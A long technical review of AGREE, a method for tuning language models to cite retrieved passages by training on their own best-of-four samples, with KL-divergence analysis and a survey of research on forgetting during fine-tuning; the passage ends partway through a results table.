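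The practical rule doesn't always select the answer that best meets the stated objective. If the four samples include both B and C, the rule selects C, although B passes and is twice as probable under the base model. If all four samples are A, the rule selects A, although A fails. Ye and colleagues accepted imperfect training answers on purpose and taught the model to list the unsupported sentences.

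They argued that training on the base model's own samples "avoids significant deviations from the original generations" and so serves the stated objective. In this example, the practical rule departs less than half as far from the base model as the formula it stands in for, and its answers are better grounded on average. Its one disadvantage is that it fails 6% of the time.

The small departure comes from the small number of samples. An answer can be the best of four only if it is among the four, and the chance of that is at most four times its base probability. So best-of-four sampling can raise no answer's probability more than fourfold, and the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Beirami and colleagues proved a tighter limit for any n:

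KL(best of n‖base) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4 this is 0.64 nats. The reason is easiest to see on a line from 0 to 1. Arrange the answers from the lowest score to the highest, and give each a stretch as long as its base probability. A covers 0 to 0.5, B covers 0.5 to 0.8, and C and D cover the rest. Sampling an answer is like picking a random point on the line, and the best of n samples corresponds to the rightmost of n points. The position u of that point has density n × u^(n−1), and its KL divergence from a uniformly random point is

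∫ n × u^(n−1) × ln(n × u^(n−1)) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Only the answer matters, so we can ignore the exact point within its stretch. Ignoring it can lower the KL divergence but never raise it, so the KL divergence between the distributions over answers is at most this large. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gave an equivalent argument with exponentially distributed variables.

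Several earlier papers had treated the formula as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues disproved this with a model that has two equally likely outputs. As the number of samples increases, the formula grows without limit, but the model's actual divergence stays below ln 2. Their proof of the bound assumes that there are finitely many possible answers and that no two have the same score. C and D tie in the example, which violates the second condition. Mroueh extended the bound to infinite sets of answers and to ties, as long as tied answers keep their relative probabilities, which they do here. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) relies on this result to connect best-of-n sampling with the KL-penalised optimum.

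The bound is nearly exact when the scores are all different and every answer is improbable, which is usually true of long answers. Ties reduce the true divergence from the base model. If the score in the example recorded only pass or fail, choosing the best of four would give a divergence of 0.46 nats instead of 0.56, and B, C and D would keep their original proportions.

Taking more samples improves grounding but gradually removes the protection:

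| Samples | Probability of B | Probability of C or D | KL cost (nats) | Bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.47 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 3.17 |

With many samples, the rule almost never selects B, the only answer the stated objective would keep. The rule approaches the model that always gives a best-grounded answer.

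Whether best-of-n makes efficient use of a given departure from the base model depends on the goal. Among distributions with the same average grounding score as best-of-four, the closest to the base model is the KL-penalised optimum with the grounding score as its reward and β of about 0.19. It departs from the base model by 0.53 nats, barely less than the 0.56 for best-of-four. Beirami and colleagues also found best-of-n close to optimal in small examples, and better than drawing until an answer passes. But they measured success by how often the selected answer outscored one from the base model, so every increase in score counted. If passing is all that matters, drawing until an answer passes is the way to pass every time with the least departure from the base model.

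Training on answers from outside the base model has no such limit. Suppose a historian writes an answer that the base model would give with probability 0.001. Training the model to give that answer every time produces a KL divergence from the base model of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Best-of-four sampling could raise the answer's probability to at most 0.004, and the bound for best-of-n sampling does not reach 6.9 nats until n is about 2,700.

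However, the bound applies to the selected answers, and a model trained on them can exceed it. AGREE's training data contain one selected answer per question. A model that memorised a 100-token answer and always repeated it would depart from the base by about 22 nats on that question, even though the base model wrote that answer. To stay within the bound, the model has to learn from many questions which kinds of answer become more likely, without memorising the particular answers. The bound also measures distance from the distribution that produced the samples. Ye and colleagues used sampling settings that favour probable words, so their samples already differed somewhat from the base model's unmodified distribution.

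## How AGREE builds training data from the base model's own answers

AGREE builds its training data from questions alone, using a retriever, the base model and an entailment model, so it needs no answers from people or from a stronger model.

### From a question to four answers

The pipeline starts with a question and no reference answer. The retriever GTR-large finds five passages in a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018. The base model receives the question, the passages and an instruction to answer in three to five sentences, with relevant details from the passages. The instruction lets the model reuse the passages' wording and ignore irrelevant passages, but doesn't mention citations.

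Ye and colleagues put no example answers in this prompt because examples could have biased the model's answers, and because they expected people to use the tuned model on new questions without supplying examples.

The base model generates four answers to each question. Ye and colleagues used two base models, Google's text-bison-001 and the chat version of Meta's Llama-2-13B. For text-bison, they set the sampling temperature to 0.5. A temperature T raises each candidate token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities before rescaling, which turns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. For Llama, they used nucleus sampling with p = 0.95, which keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches 0.95 and discards the rest. In the same example, it would keep all three tokens because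 the first two add up to only 0.9.

A low temperature also makes the four answers more alike, and choosing the best of four nearly identical answers achieves little.

### Adding citations and choosing an answer

The entailment model is the 11-billion-parameter checker from the *TRUE* project. It scores every sentence of an answer against each of the five passages, and the highest of the five scores determines what happens to the sentence:

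| Highest score | Citation | Listed as unsupported? |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | The highest-scoring passage | No |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.7 | None | No |
| 0.5 or below | None | Yes |

The checker's normal cut-off for support is 0.5. Ye and colleagues set a higher cut-off for citations to make them more precise, so sentences that score between the two get neither a citation nor a label.

Each sentence gets at most one citation, so a sentence that needs two passages to support it can't be marked as supported. In the example about American independence, P1 dates the Declaration and P2 dates the treaty. A sentence saying that the treaty came seven years after the Declaration follows from the two together, but the checker should reject it against either one alone. The training data would then list the sentence as unsupported, even though it would count as supported under citation recall if it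 cited both passages, because that metric joins the cited passages before checking. This probably matters most for questions that combine several facts.

The answer with the highest average score goes into the training set. This step doesn't check whether the answer is correct or complete. *Advancing Large Language Model Attribution through Self-Improving* (2024) describes a later method that also trains on a model's own answers. Besides citing well, those answers should cover the viewpoints found across several documents and ignore irrelevant ones. The method repeats the cycle of sampling, selection and training, whereas AGREE goes through it once.

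### A worked example

One of Ye and colleagues' training examples comes from StrategyQA, a dataset of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. The question is whether Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, could have seen the bald spot of Frankenstein's monster from above.

Two of the five retrieved passages are useful. Passage 1 describes the monster's square bald head in a 2004 film, and passage 4 gives the height of John Bloom, an actor who played the monster. The others concern a comic-book character, another actor and model figures. None of the printed excerpts mentions Wadlow. The selected answer has four sentences, paraphrased here:

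| | Sentence | Citation | Listed as unsupported? | Score implied by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, Wadlow could see it from above. | None | No | Above 0.5, up to 0.7 |
| 2 | The monster has a square bald head. | Passage 1 | No | Above 0.7 |
| 3 | Wadlow was 8 feet 11 inches tall. | None | Yes | 0.5 or below |
| 4 | John Bloom, who played the monster, was 7 feet 4 inches tall. | Passage 4 | No | Above 0.7 |

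Sentence 3 is true, and the model evidently took it from memory. Sentence 1 should have scored below 0.5 and been added to the list, because it depends on Wadlow's height, which none of the excerpts gives. Ye and colleagues note that some sentences without citations only explain or connect and need no source, but sentence 1 answers the question. The checker may have scored it too high.

The next step turns the answer into training text. The input contains the question and the passages again, with a longer instruction to add numbered citations and then review the answer for sentences without support. The output is the four-sentence answer with passage numbers in square brackets, followed by a heading for unsupported sentences with sentence 3 listed under it. If every sentence has support, "None" appears under the heading instead.

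That is the case in another published example, where the question is what kind of sentence contains an independent clause and a dependent clause. The answer defines a complex sentence, citing one passage for the definition and another for an explanation. It is two sentences long, although the instruction was to write three to five. One example can't establish a pattern, but the grounding score is biased toward short answers, and nothing in the selection step counteracts that bias.

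### Fine-tuning on the result

AGREE's supervised fine-tuning lowers the average of −ln M(x | Q, D), where M is the model being tuned and x is a whole training text, including its citations and its list of unsupported sentences. For one text, this is the sum of −ln p over its tokens, where p is the probability of each token given the text before it. Ye and colleagues' formula omits the logarithm and sums the probabilities of whole texts, but they describe the training objective as standard.

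No term in this loss refers to the base model, so if the tuned model stays close to it, that is because of the data and the training settings. The data probably help, because the base model already assigns high probability to most of the words. A token with probability 0.8 adds only 0.22 to the loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The citation numbers and the list of unsupported sentences probably cause most of the change early in training, because the base model did not write them.

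The training settings also limit the change to the model. Ye and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the correction is the product of two thin matrices whose shared dimension is the rank, here 32 for Llama. If W has 5,120 rows and columns, it has about 26 million weights, while the two thin matrices together have about 328,000, or 1.25% as many. They tuned Llama for four passes through the data, choosing a learning rate of 0.00001 over 0.0001 by testing on held-out data. They tuned text-bison through Google's interface for 1,000 steps. A small correction to the weights can still change the outputs a lot, but these settings make it hard to tell how much of any closeness to the base model would come from training on its own answers.

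### Why questions are enough

When Gao, Yen and colleagues introduced the ALCE benchmark, they identified the shortage of supervised data as an obstacle to training models to cite. Many questions had reference answers, but those answers rarely cited particular passages. AGREE avoids this problem by taking answers from the base model and citations from the entailment model, so only the questions have to be collected.

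Ye and colleagues took 2,500 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and 1,000 examples each from StrategyQA and FEVER, a dataset of claims to verify. An earlier version of their paper lists 3,500 from Natural Questions and 1,500 from each of the other two. They chose these datasets because they require different kinds of reasoning.

AGREE uses only the questions from these datasets, although they contain much more. StrategyQA, for example, gives each question a true-or-false answer, relevant facts and a breakdown into simpler steps. Because AGREE doesn't need this information, it can work in a field where nobody has written reference answers, such as a company's support documents. But it also trains the model on wrong answers if the passages appear to support them. For StrategyQA, the researchers could easily have discarded samples with the wrong yes or no,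 but the data would then have depended on reference answers.

### Why unsupported sentences stay in

AGREE could have deleted sentence 3 from the Wadlow answer, but that would have taught the model to give a verdict on Wadlow without mentioning his height. It could also have discarded the whole answer for having too little support. Ye and colleagues decided against a fixed minimum score because answers to open-ended questions tend to score lower than answers to factual ones, so a strict threshold would have left mostly easy questions in the training data.

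After training, the labels also let the model find the gaps in its own answer and search for passages to fill them (Ye and Sun, 2024, *Effective large language model adaptation for improved grounding*).

The drawback of keeping these sentences is that the model learns to write unsupported statements as well as to list them. Readers who see the answer without the list don't benefit from the labels.

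Labelling whole sentences is also imprecise, because sources may support only part of a sentence. *CiteEval* (2025) gives the example of a sentence saying that a network hub repeats everything it hears, while a switch can identify and direct traffic. The sources support only the part about the hub. AGREE has to label the sentence as a whole, and a citation would wrongly suggest that the source also supports the part about the switch. *CiteEval* lets annotators and models add a citation numbered 0 for facts from the model's memory, so the sentence can have both kinds of citation. *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (2025) goes further and has the model cite its own knowledge with a confidence score.

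AGREE's labels are a weak guide to whether an answer is correct. Ye and colleagues ranked answers by the share of their sentences that the tuned model had cited, then measured correctness as they kept more or fewer of the top-ranked answers. On Natural Questions the ranking scored 54.5, against 50.0 for a random order, and on the other three datasets the gain was between 0.9 and 1.5 points. The tuned model cited most sentences in most answers, so the share of cited sentences did little to identify the correct answers.

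The citations also don't show where a statement came from. In AGREE's training data, the base model writes each sentence first, and the entailment model then finds a passage that supports it. The base model had the passages in its input, but it may have drawn the fact from its training instead. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) lists AGREE among the methods that improve support without addressing where statements come from.

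Abbas and colleagues tested whether models answer from memory by changing a fact, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asking the question again. A model that repeats the original date must have used its memory. Across six Qwen and Llama models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of testable claims. The four largest models attached citations to at least 89% of the remembered claims, about as often as to other claims. Entailment models did no better than chance at telling remembered claims from the others. The rate of remembered claims depended on the size of the change. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 4.6% when the new date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. Abbas and colleagues did not test models tuned with AGREE, so how often those models answer from memory is unknown, but nothing in AGREE's training would discourage it.

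### Searching again at answer time

The tuned model can use its list of unsupported sentences to improve an answer. Ye and colleagues call this test-time adaptation, although the model's weights don't change. The procedure has a fixed budget of rounds:

1. Retrieve passages for the question.
2. Have the model write an answer with citations and a list of unsupported sentences.
3. Save the cited passages.
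4. If the list has any sentences, search for passages that match them. If it is empty, retrieve more passages for the original question.
5. Put the saved passages first, add the new ones up to the number that the model can take, and return to step 2.

In the Wadlow example, searching with the sentence about Wadlow's height should find an article about him. The next round would keep passages 1 and 4, add the new passage, and give the model a source for sentence 3.

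The model writes a new answer each time without seeing the old one, so it may reword or drop sentences that already had good support. The procedure returns the last answer even if an earlier one had better citations.

For text-bison, the extra rounds raised answer recall (the share of reference answers that appear in the model's answers) from 50.0 to 53.1 on Natural Questions. They also raised citation recall from 33.4 to 39.2 on StrategyQA and from 55.8 to 60.2 on a set of customer-support questions. Some of these gains may come from reading more passages, since the procedure keeps retrieving them even when the model lists no unsupported sentences.

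### Results against few-shot prompting

Ye and colleagues compared AGREE with few-shot prompting, in which the untuned model receives a few example answers with citations, and with adding citations after the answer is complete. They tested on new questions from Natural Questions and StrategyQA and on three datasets that they had not used in training. ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions, QAMPARI asks for lists, and Enterprise is a private set of customer-support questions. The table leaves out the extra rounds of retrieval:

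| Test set | Measure | text-bison, few-shot | text-bison, AGREE | Llama, few-shot | Llama, AGREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Citation recall | 52.1 | 67.9 | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| StrategyQA | Citation recall | 13.6 | 33.4 | 20.6 | 25.5 |
| ASQA | Citation precision | 49.8 | 74.5 | 39.4 | 55.3 |
| QAMPARI | Citation precision | 24.5 | 64.5 | 10.4 | 43.6 |
| Enterprise | Citation recall | 30.2 | 55.8 | 30.6 | 50.6 |

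Both models are long out of date, so little can be inferred from their scores about what current models can do. But the improvement was large on every test set, including the three that contributed no training questions. StrategyQA remained the hardest, which fits the rule that a single passage must support the whole sentence. The true gains may be smaller, because the same entailment model produced the training citations and scored the results.

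Correctness changed much less. With text-bison, answer recall on Natural Questions rose from 47.6 to 50.0, and the QAMPARI score fell from 20.3 to 20.1. With Llama, the scores rose from 45.8 to 47.9 on Natural Questions and from 35.2 to 35.7 on ASQA, but fell from 65.5 to 65.0 on StrategyQA. Ye and colleagues attributed the similar scores to both methods using the same passages. Enterprise has no reference answers, and its citation scores don't measure whether the answers became less useful.

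The clearest loss was in Llama's correctness on QAMPARI, which fell from 21.0 to 17.1, or to 18.6 in the earlier version of the results. An answer gets full marks for five correct items, or for all of them if the reference list is shorter. The tuned model had learned from short prose answers and may have listed fewer items, while the few-shot prompt showed the list format. Its citation recall on the same questions rose from 10.2 to about 40, so the items it did list were much better supported.

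Selecting the best of several sampled answers provides some of the benefit without any tuning. Gao, Yen and colleagues sampled four cited answers from ChatGPT for each ASQA question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. Average citation recall rose from 73.6 to 84.8, while correctness barely changed, from 40.4 to 40.2. But this method requires generating four answers and running the entailment model for every question a user asks. AGREE samples and selects answers during training, and afterward needs to generate only one answer per question.

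In an ablation, Ye and colleagues also used Natural Questions as the only source of training questions, and concluded that gains from tuning on small datasets can carry over to other domains. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) makes this look less dependable. It describes tuning six open models on a single dataset of cited answers, WebGLM-QA. All six improved on new questions from that dataset, but most did worse on ASQA than they had with few-shot prompting. Only the Llama 2 models, which had been poor at citing before, improved on all three test sets. AGREE's success with Llama 2 may be partly due to the same low starting point. The comparison doesn't settle whether a single dataset is enough, because AGREE also used the model's own answers for training, while the six models learned from ready-made ones.

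### Did the tuned model stay close?

Ye and colleagues did not test their claim that the training data "avoids significant deviations". They reported citation quality, answer correctness and the number of tokens used. They did not report KL divergence or edit distance between the tuned and base models' answers, or scores on unrelated tasks before and after tuning.

The correctness scores are the closest available evidence, but they are weak because two answers can contain the same reference date and differ in everything else. The scores also compare the tuned model with a few-shot prompted model, whereas the base model wrote the training answers without examples in its prompt. A direct test would give the base model its original prompt, remove the citations from the tuned model's answers, and compare the two sets. *SelfCite* (2025), which also selects the best of several samples and then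 trains on preferences, comes closer to this test by comparing the correctness of answers written with and without citations, after removing the citations. That comparison would still miss changes in wording or emphasis.

A remark in Ye and colleagues' appendix suggests that tuning did cause some drift from the base model. They evaluated a single answer per question because the tuned models' answers showed "less variation", though they give no figure for it. Less variation is a form of drift, even if the base model would still write every answer. Llama's weights are public, so the researchers could have estimated its divergence directly from the base and tuned models' probabilities.

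## Whether training on the base model's own samples prevents drift

Ye and colleagues expected AGREE's tuned model to stay close to the base model because it learned from the base model's own answers. They didn't test this, but other researchers have tested the idea on mathematics, tool use and general knowledge. Their results depend heavily on when the model generates its training answers. AGREE uses self-generated data, which the base model generates once, before training starts. With on-policy data, the model keeps generating new answers as training changes it.

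### Rewriting the reference answers

The best early evidence for self-generated data comes from Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They started from datasets with reference answers and had the model put each answer into its own words:

1. Show the model the instruction and the reference answer, and ask it to write its own response using the reference as a guide.
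2. Check the response. For a mathematics problem, compare its final answer with the reference's.
3. Keep the response if it passes, and otherwise keep the reference answer.
4. Fine-tune the model on the results, with only the instruction in its input.

They called this self-distillation fine-tuning and tried it on Llama-2-7b-chat. The table shows the effect of tuning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The AlpacaEval win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model on 805 varied instructions.

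| Measure (%) | Before tuning | Original answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 29.4 | 31.9 | 34.4 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 66.0 | 23.4 | 66.7 |
| Safe replies to harmful requests | 99.8 | 82.1 | 87.1 |
| Safe replies when the requests include jailbreak text | 88.9 | 54.8 | 65.6 |

Rewriting removed the whole loss in win rate but less than a third of the loss in safety. GSM8K's reference answers are short calculations, so the model may have learned a terse style that GPT-4 judged worse. Rewriting would prevent that, but the model would still train only on arithmetic.

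Rewriting also did not preserve some skills. After tuning on MagiCoder, a programming dataset, the model's score on writing function calls fell from 19.6 to 3.6 with the original answers and to 8.0 with the rewritten ones.

AGREE's data should be safer in one respect, because AGREE leaves the retrieved passages in the input. Yang and colleagues removed the reference answer from the input before training, so the model had to learn to produce content that it might not have generated without it.

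### Four sources of training answers

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues compared four sources of training answers, keeping only correct answers for supervised fine-tuning:

- **A larger model.** Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the answers.
- **The initial model, once.** It wrote five answers to each question before training.
- **The current model, once per epoch.** It wrote new answers before each pass through the data.
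- **The current model, at every step.** This was reinforcement learning with GRPO, which the next section explains.

They trained each model on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), or combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). They then measured the average loss on the other two, a mathematics test and two safety tests. These are the losses for the two smallest models, in percentage points:

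| Model | Trained on | Larger model's answers | Own answers, written once | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B | MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B | Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | IFEval | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

The average loss was about 21 points with the larger model's answers, 17 with the model's own answers and half a point with reinforcement learning. Using the model's own answers therefore prevented less than a fifth of the loss. It helped most on IFEval and made the result on MMLU worse.

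Reinforcement learning did not preserve the models' abilities by teaching them less. For Llama-3.1-8B, it produced larger gains than the larger model's answers on two of the three tasks:

| Trained on | Gain, larger model's answers | Loss elsewhere | Gain, reinforcement learning | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

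The researchers tested resampling once per epoch on two Qwen models, using IFEval and MMLU as the tasks. The models matched or exceeded the accuracy they had reached with the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. This is the most useful result for AGREE because the training was still ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the only change was how recently the answers had been sampled.

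In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by tuning a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on chemistry questions with four methods. GRPO and a simpler method that trained only on correct samples both sampled from the current model. The other two used fixed answers, one with only correct answers and the other with incorrect ones as well. The two methods that sampled from the current model preserved old abilities much better, and learning from incorrect answers made little difference.

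A lower learning rate also reduces forgetting. When Chen and colleagues lowered it from 0.0001 to 0.00001 for a model training on its own one-off answers, the model forgot less but was less accurate on the new task, even after more epochs. Ye and colleagues used the lower rate for Llama and trained only a small correction to its weights, so AGREE may have caused less forgetting than you would expect from the table.

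Average scores can also hide losses from reinforcement learning. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks individual test questions and reports that models lose the ability to answer some while learning to answer others. Replaying earlier successful answers during training preserved more of the models' existing abilities, so old samples can be useful alongside fresh ones.

### Forward and reverse KL

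Chen and colleagues explained the difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the direction of the KL divergence that each one minimises. Let q be the model in training and T the distribution that its training answers come from. Supervised fine-tuning lowers

E_T[−ln q(y)] = KL(T‖q) + H(T)

where H(T) is the entropy of T, which training can't change. It therefore minimises KL(T‖q), the forward KL. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(q‖π*), the reverse KL, where π* is the penalised optimum from the earlier section on AGREE's objective.

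Forward KL is large when the model gives little probability to answers that are common in the target, so minimising it spreads the model's probability over all the target's answers. Reverse KL is large when the model often gives answers that are rare in the target, so a model can keep it low by concentrating on only some of the target's answers.

This suggests that supervised fine-tuning should cause less forgetting, because its objective favors covering everything. Chen and colleagues simulated the two objectives with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for a new task, and measured how much the model overlapped each. When the model was a single curve, it forgot slightly less under the forward objective. By the time it had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new task, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old knowledge, compared with 0.70 under the reverse objective.

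The result changed when the model had two curves, one covering the old knowledge and a spare one near the new task. The reverse objective moved the spare curve to the new task and barely changed the old one. The forward objective took probability from the old curve to cover the new task, and overlap fell by 0.12. The researchers argued that a language model is more like the model with two curves, since it already has many separate abilities. But when they moved the new task farther from the spare curve, the reverse objective began to cause forgetting too.

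The simulation may exaggerate the effect of KL direction. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that in other researchers' similar comparison, the forward objective fitted only new data, while the reverse objective fitted a mixture that included the old behaviour. Chen and colleagues also drew the forward objective's samples only from the new task. Some of the advantage they attributed to reverse KL could therefore come from including the old knowledge in the target.

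### Why one-off samples go stale

The direction of the KL divergence doesn't explain why training on a model's own correct answers caused so much forgetting. As shown earlier, keeping every sampled answer that passes gives the distribution closest to the base model among those that always pass. So in theory, the one-off answers in *Retaining by Doing* gave the model an ideal target.

The drift probably comes from using only a few sampled answers to represent the whole distribution. Suppose a question has two good phrasings, the base model gives each half the time, and both pass. Training on this question should leave the model unchanged. But if the training data contain only one of the phrasings, every epoch makes that phrasing more probable. A model that learns it perfectly never gives the other, and its KL divergence from the base model on this question, KL(tuned‖base), is ln 2, or about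 0.69 nats.

If the model instead writes a new answer each time, the two phrasings are equally likely to appear and their effects cancel on average. In general, when every answer passes, the average update from fresh samples is

Σ q(y) × ∇ln q(y) = ∇Σ q(y) = 0

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. It is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. If only some answers pass and the model trains on those, the same calculation gives ∇P, the gradient of the pass rate. Fresh samples therefore move the model only in directions that raise its pass rate, apart from sampling noise. Fixed samples also teach it their incidental wording.

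Shenfeld and colleagues described training on fresh samples as two alternating steps. The first keeps only the current model's passing answers, and the second fits the model to them. They proved that under certain conditions this process converges to the passing model closest to the base, among those the model family can represent. Neural networks generally don't meet those conditions, so the proof explains why this training tends to stay close to the base model but doesn't guarantee that it will.

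Another cause of forgetting is training text that contradicts the model's confident predictions. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies words in ordinary fine-tuning data that do this and reports that ignoring them during training almost eliminated forgetting. A model's own samples contain few such words at first. More could appear if the model's predictions change during training while it is still being trained on its old samples, but this is only a conjecture.

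Training on fixed answers can still work well if they come from the right distribution, as they did in the earlier digit-labelling experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues also matched the results of reinforcement learning by fine-tuning on the outputs of a model already trained with it. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on answers saved during a reinforcement learning run and found only slightly more forgetting than the run itself caused.

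Fresh samples had an advantage even when the feedback came from the same source. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used a model as its own teacher. The teacher had a worked example added to its input, and the student was a copy without the example. The student answered the question, and training moved its word probabilities toward the teacher's. On a tool-use task, this worked better than training the student on a fixed set of the teacher's answers. The method took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. The researchers called it self-distillation fine-tuning, the same name Yang and colleagues used for a different method in which the model writes its answers once.

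### Whether distance from the base model predicts forgetting

If KL divergence reliably predicted forgetting, developers could check for drift without testing every other ability. The law that Shenfeld and colleagues proposed predicts forgetting from KL(base‖tuned) on the new task. In their digit experiment, KL(base‖tuned) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and KL(tuned‖base) explained 93%. Changes in the network's weights explained no more than 58%, and changes in its internal activations no more than 55%.

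*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) notes that the theoretical argument for reinforcement learning concerns KL(tuned‖base), while researchers usually measure the law with KL(base‖tuned). A method that keeps one small doesn't necessarily keep the other small.

Chen and colleagues found that the law held for some comparisons but not others. In all six combinations of model and task in the first table above, reinforcement learning had the lowest KL divergence and the smallest loss. But of the two kinds of fixed answers, the one with the higher divergence caused the smaller loss in four of the six combinations. For Qwen on MMLU, for example, training on the model's own answers gave a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points, while training on the larger model's answers gave a divergence of 9.2 and a loss of 11.9 points.

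KL also varies too much in scale between tasks for a single limit to be safe for all of them. The same Qwen model lost 19.5 points when training on its own Countdown answers moved it by 896 nats, but it lost 14.0 points at only 3.0 nats on MMLU. Chen and colleagues pooled all the tasks, which partly explains the modest overall correlation mentioned earlier.

Other tests also gave mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between KL and forgetting on one dataset, but often a negative one on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Each correlation was based on only six tuned models. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared two methods that moved a model's outputs almost equally far by a measure other than KL. The model retained 95% of its earlier performance with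 on-policy training and 83% with supervised fine-tuning.

Internal changes may explain some of what output distance misses. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the two kinds of training on science questions and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the network's circuits, the groups of components that perform particular tasks. The model also learned the new task more slowly with reinforcement learning.

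KL divergence distinguishes training on fresh samples from training on fixed ones, but it is a poor guide to which fixed answers are safer to train on. Measuring it for AGREE would have been informative, though a low value would not have shown that the model's other abilities were intact.

### Protecting old knowledge while using fixed answers

Drift can also be reduced without resampling. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan and colleagues kept the fixed answers and penalised changes in the model's word probabilities. They first tuned a model for one epoch on facts it already knew, to teach it the question format, and saved a copy. They then trained it on a mixture of known and new facts, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the saved copy.

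After ordinary fine-tuning, the model's accuracy on other facts it had known fell about 15 percentage points from its peak. With the penalty, accuracy fell about 2 points, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Penalties on changes to the weights were much less effective. On Alpaca, a set of varied instructions, the method reduced the drop from 7.4 to 1.7 points without making the answers less helpful.

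Facts that resembled the new ones were most at risk. When Kaplan and colleagues taught a model up to a million facts about invented places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", its accuracy on real places fell by as much as 39 points, compared with at most 4 when the names were random codes.

Kaplan and colleagues found that fine-tuning only on facts the model already knew caused almost no factual forgetting, even though the answers were fixed. They tested other facts in the same question format, whereas Chen and colleagues tested different skills in *Retaining by Doing*, so the large losses reported there don't contradict this result. A model can keep its facts and still get worse at mathematics or at refusing harmful requests.

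Staying close to the base model can also prevent learning. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models on news from after their knowledge cutoff. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with the on-policy method of Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues and with a new method, gold-conditioned distillation. The new method also uses a teacher that sees the reference answer, but it collects the teacher's word probabilities along the reference answer instead of along the student's own. Each cell gives accuracy on the news questions, followed by the average on five general tests:

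| Model | Before tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | On-policy self-distillation | Gold-conditioned distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5 / 64.4 | 36.8 / 57.4 | 10.3 / 59.7 | 38.0 / 57.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.0 / 62.0 | 35.5 / 54.7 | 7.8 / 57.6 | 38.8 / 54.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3 / 66.0 | 48.3 / 60.5 | 5.8 / 65.1 | 45.8 / 61.9 |

The on-policy method preserved the most but taught the model very little. A student model with no information about an event writes wrong answers, and the teacher's feedback on those answers may not be useful. But Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues had used the on-policy method to teach a 7-billion-parameter model about natural disasters in 2025, and the model reached 89% accuracy, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning. They tuned the settings of the methods they compared, while Zhu and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of epochs for all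 three methods, which may have put the on-policy method at a disadvantage.

Zhu and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning with a penalty for departing from the base model. A weak penalty made little difference, and stronger ones greatly reduced how much news the model learned. Kaplan and colleagues may have avoided this problem partly because their saved copy had already learned the question format. A penalty for AGREE might similarly need either to use a copy that can already cite or to leave out the citation marks, as AGREE's stated objective does.

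### What carries over to tuning for citations

None of these experiments measured citations. Of these, the closest to AGREE's setting is *SelfAug* (2025), in which Huang, Zhang and colleagues tuned models to answer questions from retrieved documents. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a benchmark that scores correct answers 1, missing answers 0 and wrong answers −1. All the tuned models in the table used LoRA, the same kind of small weight correction that AGREE used.

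| Measure | Before tuning | Reference answers | Rewritten answers | SelfAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG score (%) | −13.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
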